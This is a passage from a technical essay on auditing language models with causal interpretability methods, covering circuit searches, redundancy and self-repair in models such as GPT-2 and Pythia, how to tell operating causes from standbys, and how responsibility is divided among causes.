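Chen and colleagues therefore search for the circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising, and compare the two lists of edges. An edge found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, an edge found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and an edge on both lists belongs to an ADDER gate.

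Noising searches handle OR gates differently depending on how they choose edges. Some methods use gradients to estimate each edge's effect while every other edge stays on, and these miss all the OR edges. Greedy methods remove edges one after another and leave them out if nothing changes. Removing the first input to an OR gate makes the second necessary, so they keep the second, and which input ends up in the circuit depends on the search order. Other methods learn which edges to keep while favoring small circuits. These also tend to keep one input, and which one depends on the starting values of the learning process.

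The team tested the sorting on GPT-2 small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John at the store. They removed one or two edges leading into the same component and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Removing two edges did about as much damage as removing one for AND gates, but much more for ADDER gates. Removing a single OR edge had little effect, but the method almost guarantees this, because it lists an edge as OR only if the noising search did not select it.

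Removing the whole circuit is a better test. Across three tasks and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges, removing a circuit found in both directions did more damage than removing an equally large one found by noising alone. We would expect this if the noising circuits leave working OR inputs behind. But when the greedy and learned circuits ran on their own, the two-direction and noising-only versions reproduced the model's behavior about equally well. An auditor who checks only that a circuit can produce the harmful output would not notice that some of an OR gate's inputs are missing.

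Using both directions also made the results more stable. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the edges on which the circuits disagreed. On the Mary and John task, 5,000-edge circuits from a learned noising search disagreed with one another on about 510 more edges, on average, than those from the combined search. The difference was 127 edges for the greedy method and about 15 for the gradient method, which consistently leaves out OR edges.

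The labels are less reliable. If the noising list is longer than the denoising list, some ADDER edges will appear only on the longer list and be mislabeled as AND. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the two lists about equally long, which gave acceptable error scores in their tests. But if the lists are exactly the same length, the number of edges labeled AND must equal the number labeled OR regardless of the network, so the share labeled OR is a poor measure of how common redundancy is.

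In the four-component example, the noising list is empty and the denoising list contains only A, so the comparison labels A as an input to an OR gate. An OR gate needs at least two inputs, so the auditor can tell that at least one is missing. But B and C are on neither list, and neither is the bystander D, so the lists can't distinguish them. To find B and C, the auditor has to change more than one component at once.

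### Greedy search

A greedy search changes several components without trying every combination, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. One version starts with every component on and looks for a sufficient set. The auditor switches off each component in turn and leaves it off if the harmful output continues.

Suppose the auditor tests the four components in the order A, B, C, D. Switching off A leaves a score of 2.5, so A stays off. Switching off B would then lower the score to 1.5 and stop the output, so B stays on, and C stays on for the same reason. D is unnecessary, so it stays off. The search ends with {B, C}, the pair that one-at-a-time testing missed. If the auditor tests B first, the search ends with {A} instead. It ends with {B, C} only when A comes before both B and C, which happens in a third of the possible orders.

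This dependence on order is useful to an auditor, though annoying for a researcher who wants one definitive circuit. When two runs end with different sets, the auditor has found two ways of producing the output. It therefore makes sense to repeat the search in many orders and keep every set it finds, although no number of repetitions guarantees a complete list.

Another version builds up a set of components whose removal does damage. At each step, the auditor adds the component that causes the largest further loss with all the earlier choices still suppressed. If L(S) is the loss from suppressing the set S together, the next component h is the one with the largest value of

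L(S with h added) − L(S)

In the example, the search suppresses A first because doing so lowers the score by 2. Suppressing B as well lowers the score from 2.5 to 1.5 and stops the harmful output, so {A, B} is a blocking set. The auditor can then keep B on and repeat the search to find {A, C}.

Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) used this kind of search in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* to find attention heads that copy a domain name or an IP address from a record in the prompt. They applied it to five Qwen and Gemma models. They measured the loss as the drop in the log-probability of the correct answer's first token. The search stopped when a new head added less than 5% of the loss caused by the first one, or after 10 heads.

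The researchers compared the greedy search results with a list of 20 heads per model that they had chosen by testing heads individually. Only 3 to 5 of the 20 heads also appeared in the greedy search, yet removing either set was equally damaging. Redundancy could explain this, since different groups of heads might each be important to the same task. But the lists could also differ because the researchers built them differently. To make the list of 20, a head also had to do well in patching tests in both directions, and removing it had to hurt retrieval more than other tasks.

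Another limitation is that Kadir and colleagues searched only among the 30 heads with the largest effects when removed alone, so a head that another head completely masked could never become a candidate.

Widening the pool would not always help, because greedy search chooses its first component by the effect of removing it alone. If a later layer caps the harm score at 2, removing any one of the four components leaves the score unchanged, so there is no basis for starting with A. The auditor then has to test pairs, or suppress a random group of components and see which further removals change the score.

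### Search with guarantees

Greedy search is more useful when the auditor knows what its result guarantees. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four grades of minimality for a circuit, which here means a sufficient set of components, and higher grades take more work to reach.

| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | at least one member is indispensable | {A, D} |
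| Locally minimal | removing any one member breaks the circuit | see below |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of members breaks the circuit | {B, C} |
| Cardinally minimal | no other circuit has fewer members | {A} |

A locally minimal circuit can still contain unnecessary parts. In Hadad and colleagues' example, one component carries the correct answer and two others carry identical copies of an irrelevant signal. The network combines all three with XOR, an operation in which identical signals cancel out. Removing either copy spoils the answer because the other copy no longer cancels, but removing both leaves the answer intact. An auditor who removed one component at a time would therefore think all three were needed.

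Subset-minimal circuits are the minimal sufficient sets that NESS requires. If the system is monotone, meaning that adding components never undoes the output, a greedy search is certain to find one in a single pass. Any component the output needs when many others are on is also needed when fewer are on, so the auditor never has to retest it. The four-component example is monotone, but a network with components that suppress the harmful output may not be, and a single pass is then not guaranteed to find a minimal set.

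The number of tests needed to find a quasi-minimal circuit grows only with the logarithm of the number of components, n. One greedy pass takes about n tests. Without monotonicity, the auditor has to repeat passes until no single component can be removed, which can take on the order of n² tests and still guarantees only local minimality.

To reach the highest grade, Hadad and colleagues use a relationship between circuits and blocking sets. In a monotone system, a set of components is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one member with every blocking set. If a set shares no member with some blocking set, removing that blocking set leaves the first set intact but still stops the output, so the first set is not sufficient. Conversely, if a set is not sufficient, removing everything outside it stops the output, so the components outside it form a blocking set that shares no member with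 it.

A hitting set is a set that overlaps every set in a collection. The smallest circuit is therefore the smallest hitting set of the blocking sets, and the smallest blocking set is the smallest hitting set of the circuits. The idea has a precedent in neuroscience. Sharma and Srivastava use an earlier definition in which a "vital set" of neurons is one that overlaps every group able to sustain the behavior.

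Hadad and colleagues' search uses this relationship to work upward from small removals. In the four-component example, it would go as follows:

1. Remove each component alone. The harmful output survives all four removals, so there are no blocking sets of size one.
2. Remove each of the six pairs. Removing {A, B} or {A, C} stops the output, and removing any other pair does not.
3. Find the smallest set that overlaps both {A, B} and {A, C}. It is {A}.
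4. Run the network with only A on. The output appears, so {A} is the smallest circuit.

If the last test had failed, the search would have gone on to triples. Finding the smallest hitting set is itself NP-complete, but existing programs often solve it quickly.

Stopping at step 4 would miss B and C, because the smallest circuit leaves them out. The set {B, C} also overlaps both blocking sets, and neither B nor C does so alone. Listing all the minimal hitting sets, not just the smallest, gives {A} and {B, C}, the complete list of minimal sufficient sets. The auditor also has to check for larger blocking sets that were missed. Here the only triple left to test is {B, C, D}, since every other triple contains a blocking set already found. Removing B, C and D leaves a score of 2, so that triple doesn't block the output.

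This relationship also explains why NESS and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition gave the same components in the four-component example. In any monotone system whose components don't respond to one another, a component belongs to some minimal sufficient set exactly when it belongs to some minimal blocking set. An auditor can search for whichever kind of set is easier to find and work out the other kind without running the model again.

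Hadad and colleagues also show how to make the condition hold by choosing a demanding test. A circuit must match the full network across a continuous region around the sampled inputs. It must also match when the removed components take any values that some input in a region at least as large can produce. This test is monotone if combining parts of any two activation patterns always gives a pattern that the network could produce. Real activations may not satisfy this. With Grant and colleagues' two neurons, for example, combining two ordinary values can give a pair outside the usual circle.

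The experiments used small vision models that recognize handwritten digits, everyday objects and traffic signs, or help guide an aircraft along a taxiway. The components were neurons in the digit model and, in the others, convolutional filters, which detect local patterns. The program checked each circuit with a verifier, software that proves limits on a network's output. Depending on the model, only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits found by ordinary sampling stayed accurate across the whole input region. All the verified circuits stayed accurate, and they were only slightly larger.

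Verification was slow, however. Ordinary searches took less than a second per circuit on average, while searches that verified accuracy across the input region took 3 to 50 minutes. The team also limited the blocking sets to three components. In some runs, the greedy circuit was as small as the blocking sets allowed, which proves that no smaller one existed. Current verifiers cannot handle state-of-the-art language models, so someone auditing such a model can use the hitting-set method but would have to replace the proofs with ordinary runs.

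### Evidence from language models

Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Part of the doubt was that the effects of most joint causes might be additive. An answer can stay the same when any one component is removed even though each removal lowers its score, as in the original four-component example. In other cases, removing any one component barely changes even the score, as in the version with a cap.

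Researchers have found good evidence of redundancy at the threshold. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that take both pictures and text, using cases where a picture conflicted with what the model had learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 attention heads promoted the learned answer. When ablating the whole group changed the model's answer, ablating any one head left it unchanged 85.5% of the time. Individual ablations still reduced the learned answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so these heads were already contributing before any others were removed.

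This counts as overdetermination because of how circuits relate to blocking sets. If every sufficient set of these heads contained the same head, removing that head would change the answer. No single removal does, so if the heads form a monotone system, there must be at least two sufficient sets. The rate varies considerably between models. In PaliGemma 3B it was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

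The evidence that a score can hide redundancy is weaker. Chen and colleagues' OR edges fit this description, since restoring one affects the behavior but removing one does not. In their circuit diagrams, the edges entering an OR gate almost always come from components that do the same job, such as several induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by copying what came next the first time. But Chen and colleagues describe these edges as either backups or interchangeable. A backup that did nothing in the normal run would produce the same pattern, because switching it on in a corrupted run could restore the behavior.

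Joint ablations have the same ambiguity. In GPT-2 small, *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) found that removing a group of heads together with their standbys caused a loss of 1.30 points, while the losses from single removals added up to 0.67. A joint loss larger than the sum shows that the components can compensate for one another, but not that they were all contributing in the original run.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads in each of several models. The models lost between 3.6% and 63.7% of their ability to exploit repeated text, with the smallest losses in GPT-2-large (3.6%) and GPT-2-medium (4.7%). Other components in those two models must be able to support most of this ability, though the experiment doesn't show whether they were already doing so before the ablation.

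The same study found the opposite pattern in the four models where the five heads did matter on their own. In those models, removing the five heads and removing the rest of their group, each separately, did much more damage in total than removing the whole group at once. An AND gate behaves this way because losing either part causes much of the same failure. Heads of the same kind are therefore not necessarily redundant, even when a model has many of them.

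*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim for redundancy in ordinary operation. The team searched GPT-2 for a subnetwork that could do the Mary and John task with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the same connections. The two subnetworks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections found in either one. Each chose the right name every time. The team also found a subnetwork with just three connections, and when they excluded any one of these, the search still found another good subnetwork. They argue that these alternatives coexist in the normal model and are not backups that become active only after ablation.

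Their figures give some reason to doubt this. When they removed the first subnetwork, the rest of the model chose the right name only 46.2% of the time, no better than guessing between two names, even though it still contained more than nine-tenths of the second subnetwork. If Suzy doesn't throw, Billy's rock still breaks the bottle, but here the task failed with most of the supposed second cause in place. Perhaps the 96 shared connections are essential, or the leftover connections interfere, in which case the system isn't monotone. Either way, the experiment shows that each subnetwork can do the task in isolation, but not that both were doing it in the same run.

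There is also some evidence against a complete second mechanism. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the circuits that four models use to distinguish living things from objects, removed each circuit and ran the same search on what remained. The second search found almost nothing in any of the models. The paper notes that this test could miss redundancy spread thinly over many connections. It could also miss redundancy inside the circuit. If an auditor removed A, B and C together from the four-component example, nothing useful would remain, even though A was redundant with B and C.

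Simultaneous redundancy therefore occurs in models that process language, at least when the auditor measures whether an answer appears. Redundancy that also cannot be detected with a continuous score is plausible, and some experiments suggest it, but they have not ruled out standbys. Recording the score is sensible either way, because it would have revealed many of the heads in Qwen-VL whose removal left the answer unchanged.

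### Several causes and several explanations

A search that returns several circuits may have found several causes of an output, or several competing explanations of the same computation that fit the evidence equally well. Several circuits can all be causes, just as Suzy's rock and Billy's rock are both causes of a bottle breaking when they hit it together. But competing explanations of how a network computes something cannot all be right.

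Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, show how many explanations a single behavior can have. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behavior perfectly. On average, each circuit had more than 500 consistent interpretations of what its neurons were computing.

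They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR. One checks whether at least one input is true and whether both are, then combines the results. The other checks separately whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is. Both algorithms matched the network's internal activations perfectly under a standard intervention test, and there were 159 ways to match one or the other to its neurons.

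The number of circuits overstates the number of causes, because a working circuit usually still works when unnecessary components are added. In the four-component example, 10 of the 16 possible sets are sufficient for the harmful output, but only {A} and {B, C} are minimal. Méloux and colleagues counted every working circuit, minimal or not. The two XOR algorithms are a more serious problem, because removing unnecessary neurons does not rule out either one.

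The problem seems to persist in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits. These networks were all tiny compared with a language model.

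Méloux and colleagues allow that there may be no single right explanation. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that lets them do so. This applies to an auditor who wants to stop a harmful output, because removing a blocking set works whichever algorithm the network uses. But an auditor who has to say what produced a particular answer needs more than a circuit that could have produced it.

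The NESS test helps here because it accepts only conditions that actually held. When a circuit runs with everything else switched off, its later components receive different inputs and may take values they never had in the original run. The auditor can check this by comparing the circuit's activations in the two runs. If they match, the circuit is a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the output. If they differ, the isolated run shows only what the network can do without its other parts, and the auditor should not yet report the circuit's components as causes of the output.

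## Telling an operating cause from a standby

GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three attention heads, called name movers, do most of the copying of her name to the output. The usual measure of success on this task is the margin, which is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averages 2.57 in the intact model. When Gong and colleagues removed all three name movers together in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the margin fell by only 0.28.

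The three name movers had been contributing much more than that. Their combined direct contribution, which excludes any effect they have through later components, added 2.52 to the margin. After their removal, the combined direct contribution of eight heads that earlier researchers had labeled as backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. That of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to 0.39, so they made up for slightly more of the loss than the backups did.

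An auditor investigating a harmful output would want to know which of these heads helped produce it and which began to matter only after the ablation. The backups look like standbys, which would make this a case of preemption. But a component can also compensate for a loss by suppressing the answer less, in which case it was already affecting the output before the ablation and was not a standby.

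### Early work on self-repair

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, first mapped the heads that GPT-2 small uses for this task. They found the backups by knocking out the name movers and seeing which heads took over their role. They also found negative name movers, which lower the correct name's score, and speculated that these heads make the model's prediction less confident so that its mistakes produce a smaller loss.

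In 2023 McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from the language model Chinchilla 7B and saw other layers compensate. They called this the Hydra effect, and researchers now use "self-repair" as the general term for such compensation. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) distinguishes self-repair from a model's ability to recover when part of its input text is damaged.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, described two mechanisms of self-repair that need no standby. One is layer normalization, which rescales the network's running total to a standard size, so removing one contributor can make the others count for more. In the other, some components partly erase what earlier ones wrote. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit, which causes a later one to subtract 0.7, leaving a net effect of 0.3. Without the early component,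 the later one has nothing to erase, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. The 0.7 difference counts as self-repair even though nothing has taken over the early component's job. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single explanation.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned a model on the name task and found that self-repair after removing one name mover increased during training. The paper suggests that training increased the number of backups, but did not test this.

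### Removing the known causes first

Mueller suggested in 2024 that preemption might be easier to find than simultaneous overdetermination, because investigators can remove the components they already know about and see what then starts to affect the output. Gong and colleagues turned this idea into a score, which they call conditional co-ablation. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set S of components already known to be operating, such as the three name movers.
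2. Ablate a candidate component by itself and measure how much the output changes.
3. Ablate S, then ablate S and the candidate together, and measure the change between those two runs.
4. Subtract the first change from the second.

score = (effect of removing the candidate with S off) − (effect of removing it with S on)

The method measures a change by the variance in how far each possible next word's logit moved. Each word is weighted by the probability the normal model gave it. A shift that moves every logit equally has zero variance, as it should, because it leaves the model's predictions the same.

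We can try this on the earlier example, in which the standby component E contributes 2 when A is off. For simplicity, let the effect be the squared change in the harm score. Removing E has no effect when A is on, but lowers the harm score from 4.5 to 2.5 when A is off, an effect of 4, so E scores 4. B, C and D each have the same effect whether A is on or off, so they score 0.

Gong and colleagues prove that an auditor may need this second baseline. Their example has an operating component q, a backup b and an irrelevant component n, all with a value of 1 in the normal run. The output is

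q + (1 − q)b

and n does not appear in the equation.

| Removed | Output |
|---|---|
| nothing | 1 |
| b | 1 |
| n | 1 |
| q | 1 |
| q and b | 0 |
| q and n | 1 |

b and n differ only once q is removed. In the normal run, they have the same activation, and removing or slightly adjusting either one has no effect, so any score based only on those measurements must rank them equally.

However, the proof does not show that b was a standby. The formula can also be written as q + b − qb, which swapping q and b does not change. With on-off values it is an OR gate, as with the two rocks that hit the bottle together. If the auditor had removed b first, the method would have given q the same positive score. The score can therefore show that a component is redundant with the chosen set, but it cannot by itself show whether that component was a standby or a cause that was operating all along.

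### How well the score finds backups

On GPT-2 small, Gong and colleagues checked the ranking against the eight labeled backups. A random backup ranked above a random other head 94.1% of the time (an AUC of 0.941; guessing gives 0.5). The best importance score based only on the normal run reached 0.665, and ablating heads one at a time reached 0.603. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers gave 0.758, so much of the improvement came from comparing the model with and without them.

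Only four of the eight backups ranked among the first eight heads, and about six among the first twenty. The backups were easier to detect in the normal run than the figure of 0.665 suggests. Ranking heads by how closely their activity rose and fell with that of the name movers gave 0.93 without any ablation. This is consistent with the proof, which covers only measurements of each component by itself.

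The researchers also checked whether any equally severe disturbance would have exposed the backups. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing these sets gave an average AUC of 0.40, worse than guessing. Removing just one of the name movers still reached 0.94, but removing four unrelated heads along with the correct three lowered the result to 0.74. An auditor is therefore safer starting from an incomplete list of operating components than from one that includes doubtful candidates.

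There is less evidence that the method works elsewhere, since only GPT-2 small has a labeled set of backups to check against. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed four induction heads plus ten heads chosen by the score, which did 1.9 to 22.5 times as much damage as removing the same four plus ten random heads. But the normal-run method, which reached only 0.665 on GPT-2 small, did slightly better when averaged over model families, with 6.9 times the random damage against 6.7 for the score. In a separate test on GPT-2 small, the score agreed with a direct measure of each head's role in self-repair in eleven of twelve cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12.

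### The freezing test

Gong and colleagues tested whether particular heads carried out the self-repair by holding them at their outputs from the normal run after removing the name movers. They did this at the position where the model gives its answer and let later computation continue. This is the same operation as freezing variables in the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. The name movers are the candidate cause, the backups belong to the frozen set W, and the experiment measures the output when the backups cannot respond.

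Freezing the eight labeled backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57, to about 1.72. Freezing the eight heads that the score ranked highest lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. One of the normal-run methods picked eight heads, none of them labeled backups, and freezing those lowered the margin by 1.36. So the labeled backups cannot fully explain the self-repair.

The average margin of 1.72 still favors Mary, but an auditor who froze only the labeled backups can't conclude from this that the choice of name did not depend on the name movers. The modified definition allows any other variables to be frozen at their actual values. If every other component had kept its normal contribution, losing the name movers' 2.52 would have left an average margin of only about 0.05. At least some of the name movers are part of a cause on any prompt where removing them while freezing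 some set of other heads makes the model prefer the wrong name.

Freezing can also distinguish a standby from a simultaneous cause, which the co-ablation score cannot. In the four-component example, B has the same value whether A is on or off, so freezing B makes no difference. E changes from 0 to 1 when A is removed, and freezing it at 0 cancels the compensation.

This works only if the auditor freezes the right variable. In the proof's example, b has the value 1 in both runs, so freezing b does nothing. The term (1 − q)b, the part of b's signal that reaches the output, does change between runs. Likewise, in the Suzy and Billy example, the auditor needs to freeze the fact that Billy's rock missed the bottle, not the fact that he threw it. An auditor who freezes a head's output may miss a standby if a later component controls whether that output has any effect.

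Other researchers set the standby aside in different ways. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) repairs the but-for test by removing the actual cause and every preempted action, then checking whether the effect still occurs. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) instead cuts the link through which the backup would act, so Billy's rock could hit the bottle without determining whether it breaks.

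Removing a standby has the same effect as freezing it only if the standby contributed nothing in the normal run. Removing the name movers and the backups together lowered GPT-2 small's margin by 1.30, while removing the name movers and freezing the backups lowered it by 0.85. The difference is roughly what the backups contributed in the normal run. Freezing is therefore the better test of the name movers, because the drop from joint removal also includes the loss of the backups' normal contribution.

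### Counterweights that were already active

Gong and colleagues also weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter. The size of the backups' output rose to 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and finally 15.0% above its original level. These increases were nearly equal from the start, whereas the output of a component that switched on when the name movers failed would probably have stayed level for a while and then jumped.

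Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that in most apparent self-repair, the components that seem to compensate are counterweights, which already pull against the operating component in the normal run. On their account, weakening the operating component reduces the counterweights' pull, so nothing new has to switch on.

To test this, they gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements that were identical except that one was true and the other false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers treated these neurons as the core and changed their activation by a measured amount, which they call a dose:

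λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the opposite statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference in its activation between the true and false statements, and −1 gives it its value from the opposite statement.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3 and Δ is −4. Setting the neuron to 3 on the true statement gives a dose of 0. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which gives a dose of −1.5. This does more than remove the signal for "true", because 0 is past 1, the value that signals "false". This is another reason to choose the replacement value carefully.

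Ahmad and colleagues then measured 81 later directions in the networks, most of them single neurons. A direction's contribution was the amount of margin lost when they replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement. They fitted a straight line to each direction's contribution:

contribution = own + γλ

The slope γ is the strength of a direction's link to the core, and "own" is what the direction contributes when the core carries no signal. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 directions. It was negative for 52 of these, called counterweights, and positive for the other 16, called relays because they pass on the core's signal.

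One counterweight neuron in Gemma-2-9B shows how weaker opposition can look like self-repair. On true statements, its fitted contribution is −0.33 − 0.73λ, where λ is the dose. This is −1.06 in the normal run (λ = 1), so the neuron works against the correct verdict, and −0.33 at a dose of 0. An auditor who saw only the increase of 0.73 might think the neuron had started to support the correct verdict, when it was still opposing it, but less strongly.

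The link also tended to be stronger, with a steeper slope, for directions whose input weights more closely matched what the core writes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the models). An auditor could use this match to list likely compensators before ablating anything, but not to tell whether a given direction is a counterweight or a relay.

Ahmad and colleagues checked the lines at doses of +½ and −½, which they had not used for fitting, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation there. But joining the neighboring measurements predicted these points better, as did a gentle curve, so the check shows that the response is smooth but not that it is exactly straight. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the lines no longer fit. They also chose the 81 directions because their weights favor or suppress words about truth and falsehood, so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not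 hold for other components.

They repeated the experiment on the name task in GPT-2 small, using two of the three name movers as the core. Ten heads from the published circuit come late enough to be affected. Seven fit the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Head 10.7 is a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of whatever word the model is about to predict.

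The two studies differ over head 10.6. Gong and colleagues present it as a dormant backup because its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when they removed the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues could not distinguish its slope from zero. The findings do not strictly contradict each other, since Gong's team removed three heads, Ahmad's adjusted two, and they measured contributions differently. But they suggest that a head's status as a backup can depend on the experiment.

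### Whether "preemption" is still the right word

In preemption, the second route to the outcome never operates, so the term seems wrong if the compensating components were already working in the normal run.

But a straight-line response does not show whether a component is an operating cause or a standby. In the earlier example, E contributes 2(1 − a), so its contribution rises in a straight line from 0 to 2 as we lower A from 1 to 0. E has a fixed negative link to A, but it contributes nothing in the normal run, so for an audit it is a standby. The slope measures how a component would respond to a change, so to decide whether the component helped produce the output, we need its contribution before anything changed.

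| Normal contribution | Example | After weakening or removal | Role in the normal run |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero | component E | 0 to 2 | standby |
| positive | the eight backups in GPT-2 small | 0.57 to 1.68 | contributor with some capacity in reserve |
| negative | the counterweight in Gemma-2-9B | −1.06 to −0.33 | opponent of the output |

The term "preemption" fits the first row but only partly fits the second, because the backups were already adding 0.57. Those backups count as causes under the NESS test if their contribution was necessary to some sufficient set, which depends on where the auditor sets the threshold. In the third row, nothing was preempted. A component that only subtracts from the score can never be a necessary part of a sufficient set, so it is not a cause of the output. Such a component also makes the system non-monotone.

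Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that have no link to the core in the normal run and become active only after ablation. They also studied only single-word answers. It is therefore too early to conclude that language models have no true standbys.

An auditor can test the operating component without settling this dispute over whether the compensating component is a standby or a counterweight. Freezing the compensating component at its normal value prevents compensation either way, because a standby stays inactive and a counterweight keeps opposing the output as strongly as before. The dispute matters when the auditor has to describe what the compensating component was doing.

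### Dividing self-repair into its parts

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, developed a way of measuring the different kinds of self-repair together. They removed retrieval heads, which do the name movers' job, and accounted for the change in the margin with one equation:

H = D − R − B − N

D is the direct contribution lost by removing the heads, and H is the drop that remains in the output. The other three terms are forms of self-repair. R is the release of suppression, meaning how much less the copy-suppression heads subtract than before. B is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLP layers, and N is the effect of the final normalization.

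The team applied this to six models in the Pythia family, all trained on the same data in the same order. They adjusted the ablations so that each model lost a contribution of about 0.8. For the last column of the table, they also held the main backup heads and two copy-suppression heads at their normal outputs.

| Model | D | R | B | N | H | H with responses frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
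| 410M | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 1.02 | 0.05 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.03 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

These figures support both accounts of self-repair, but in different models. In the 410M model, most of the self-repair came from suppressors easing off, as the counterweight account predicts. In the 1B and 1.4B models, release contributed almost nothing, and the other components compensated for the whole loss. But a large B does not prove that a model has true standbys. B includes retrieval heads that the researchers left in place, and it could include counterweights that do not meet their definition of copy suppression.

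Normalization played a small part in most of these models. Ahmad and colleagues also found that it explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. When Gong and colleagues held the normalization scale fixed, the backups kept about 80% of their increase in effect.

Another experiment suggests that backups and suppressors respond to different signals. Gupta and colleagues blocked the retrieval heads' output from reaching selected later heads while leaving it available to the rest of the network. The suppressors still suppressed less, but the backups barely responded. The backups therefore seem to react to wider changes in the computation, not just to the missing input from the heads they replace.

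The larger models repaired much less of the damage, partly because they had less suppression to release. In the normal run, the copy-suppression heads subtracted about 1.1 from the margin in the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model. The backups still mattered in the 12B model, where freezing them alone raised the remaining drop from 0.58 to 0.88. However, the response there involved 34 heads, compared with one in the 1B model, so an auditor would have many more to find and freeze.

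The 2.8B model shows a limit of the freezing test. With the responses frozen, the margin fell by 1.77, twice the contribution lost by removing the heads. Holding heads at their normal outputs in a damaged network also affects later computation, which can cause further damage. The result is good evidence that the responses protected the output, but the auditor should not report 1.77 as the removed heads' contribution.

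### When a single ablation finds the operating cause

Mueller expected simple ablation to miss only the standby, but Gong and colleagues say that methods based on the intact model can also underestimate the operating component. Who is right depends on how much the rest of the network compensates when the operating component is removed.

In Pythia-12B, 68% of the lost contribution showed up in the output, so an auditor would easily notice the retrieval heads, as Mueller expected. In GPT-2 small, the figure was 11%, so the name movers' effect was still visible, but an auditor who kept only components above a cut-off might well have dropped the name movers.

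In the three smallest Pythia models, compensation fully offset or more than offset the loss of the retrieval heads. Removing these heads in the 1B model raised the margin by 0.23, so an auditor relying on ablation alone would have concluded that they had been pushing the model away from the right answer. This mistake is more serious than a null result because it looks like a positive finding.

Partial compensation is also enough to hide a cause if the auditor records only the model's answer. Without its name movers, GPT-2 small still had an average margin of 2.29, well above zero, below which it would prefer the wrong name. Mueller's statement therefore holds when compensation is incomplete and the auditor measures a continuous score.

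The trend in the Pythia models suggests that single ablations may be more informative in larger models, at least on this task. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar trend in OPT, another model family, when they damaged the retrieval heads by storing their weights less precisely. But their largest model had 12 billion parameters, and all their prompts followed simple templates about names. Nobody yet knows how completely a frontier model would compensate for the loss of a component behind a harmful answer. An auditor should therefore run the freezing test even when a single ablation has shown an effect.

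## Dividing responsibility among several causes

In the four-component example, the harmful output appears if A is on, or if B and C are both on. The NESS test and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition count all three as causes and do not rank them, even though A was enough by itself and B and C were enough only together. An auditor who has time to study only one component, or who has to tell a regulator how much each one mattered, needs to know how the causes compare.

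A yes-or-no test of causation misses differences in degree, which Halpern illustrates with two elections. Each of the winning candidate's voters counts as a cause of his victory whether he wins 11–0 or 6–5, but each seems to have had more to do with the result in the close election. Researchers have proposed several formulas to quantify this difference. The formulas measure different things, so they give different numbers for the same four components.

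### Degree of responsibility

In 2004 Hana Chockler and Halpern defined the degree of responsibility of a cause as

1 / (N + 1)

where N is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that cause. At 6–5, the result already depends on each of the winner's voters, so N is 0 and each has a degree of 1. At 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides before one more switch would change the winner, so each of the eleven has a degree of 1/6. Anything that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

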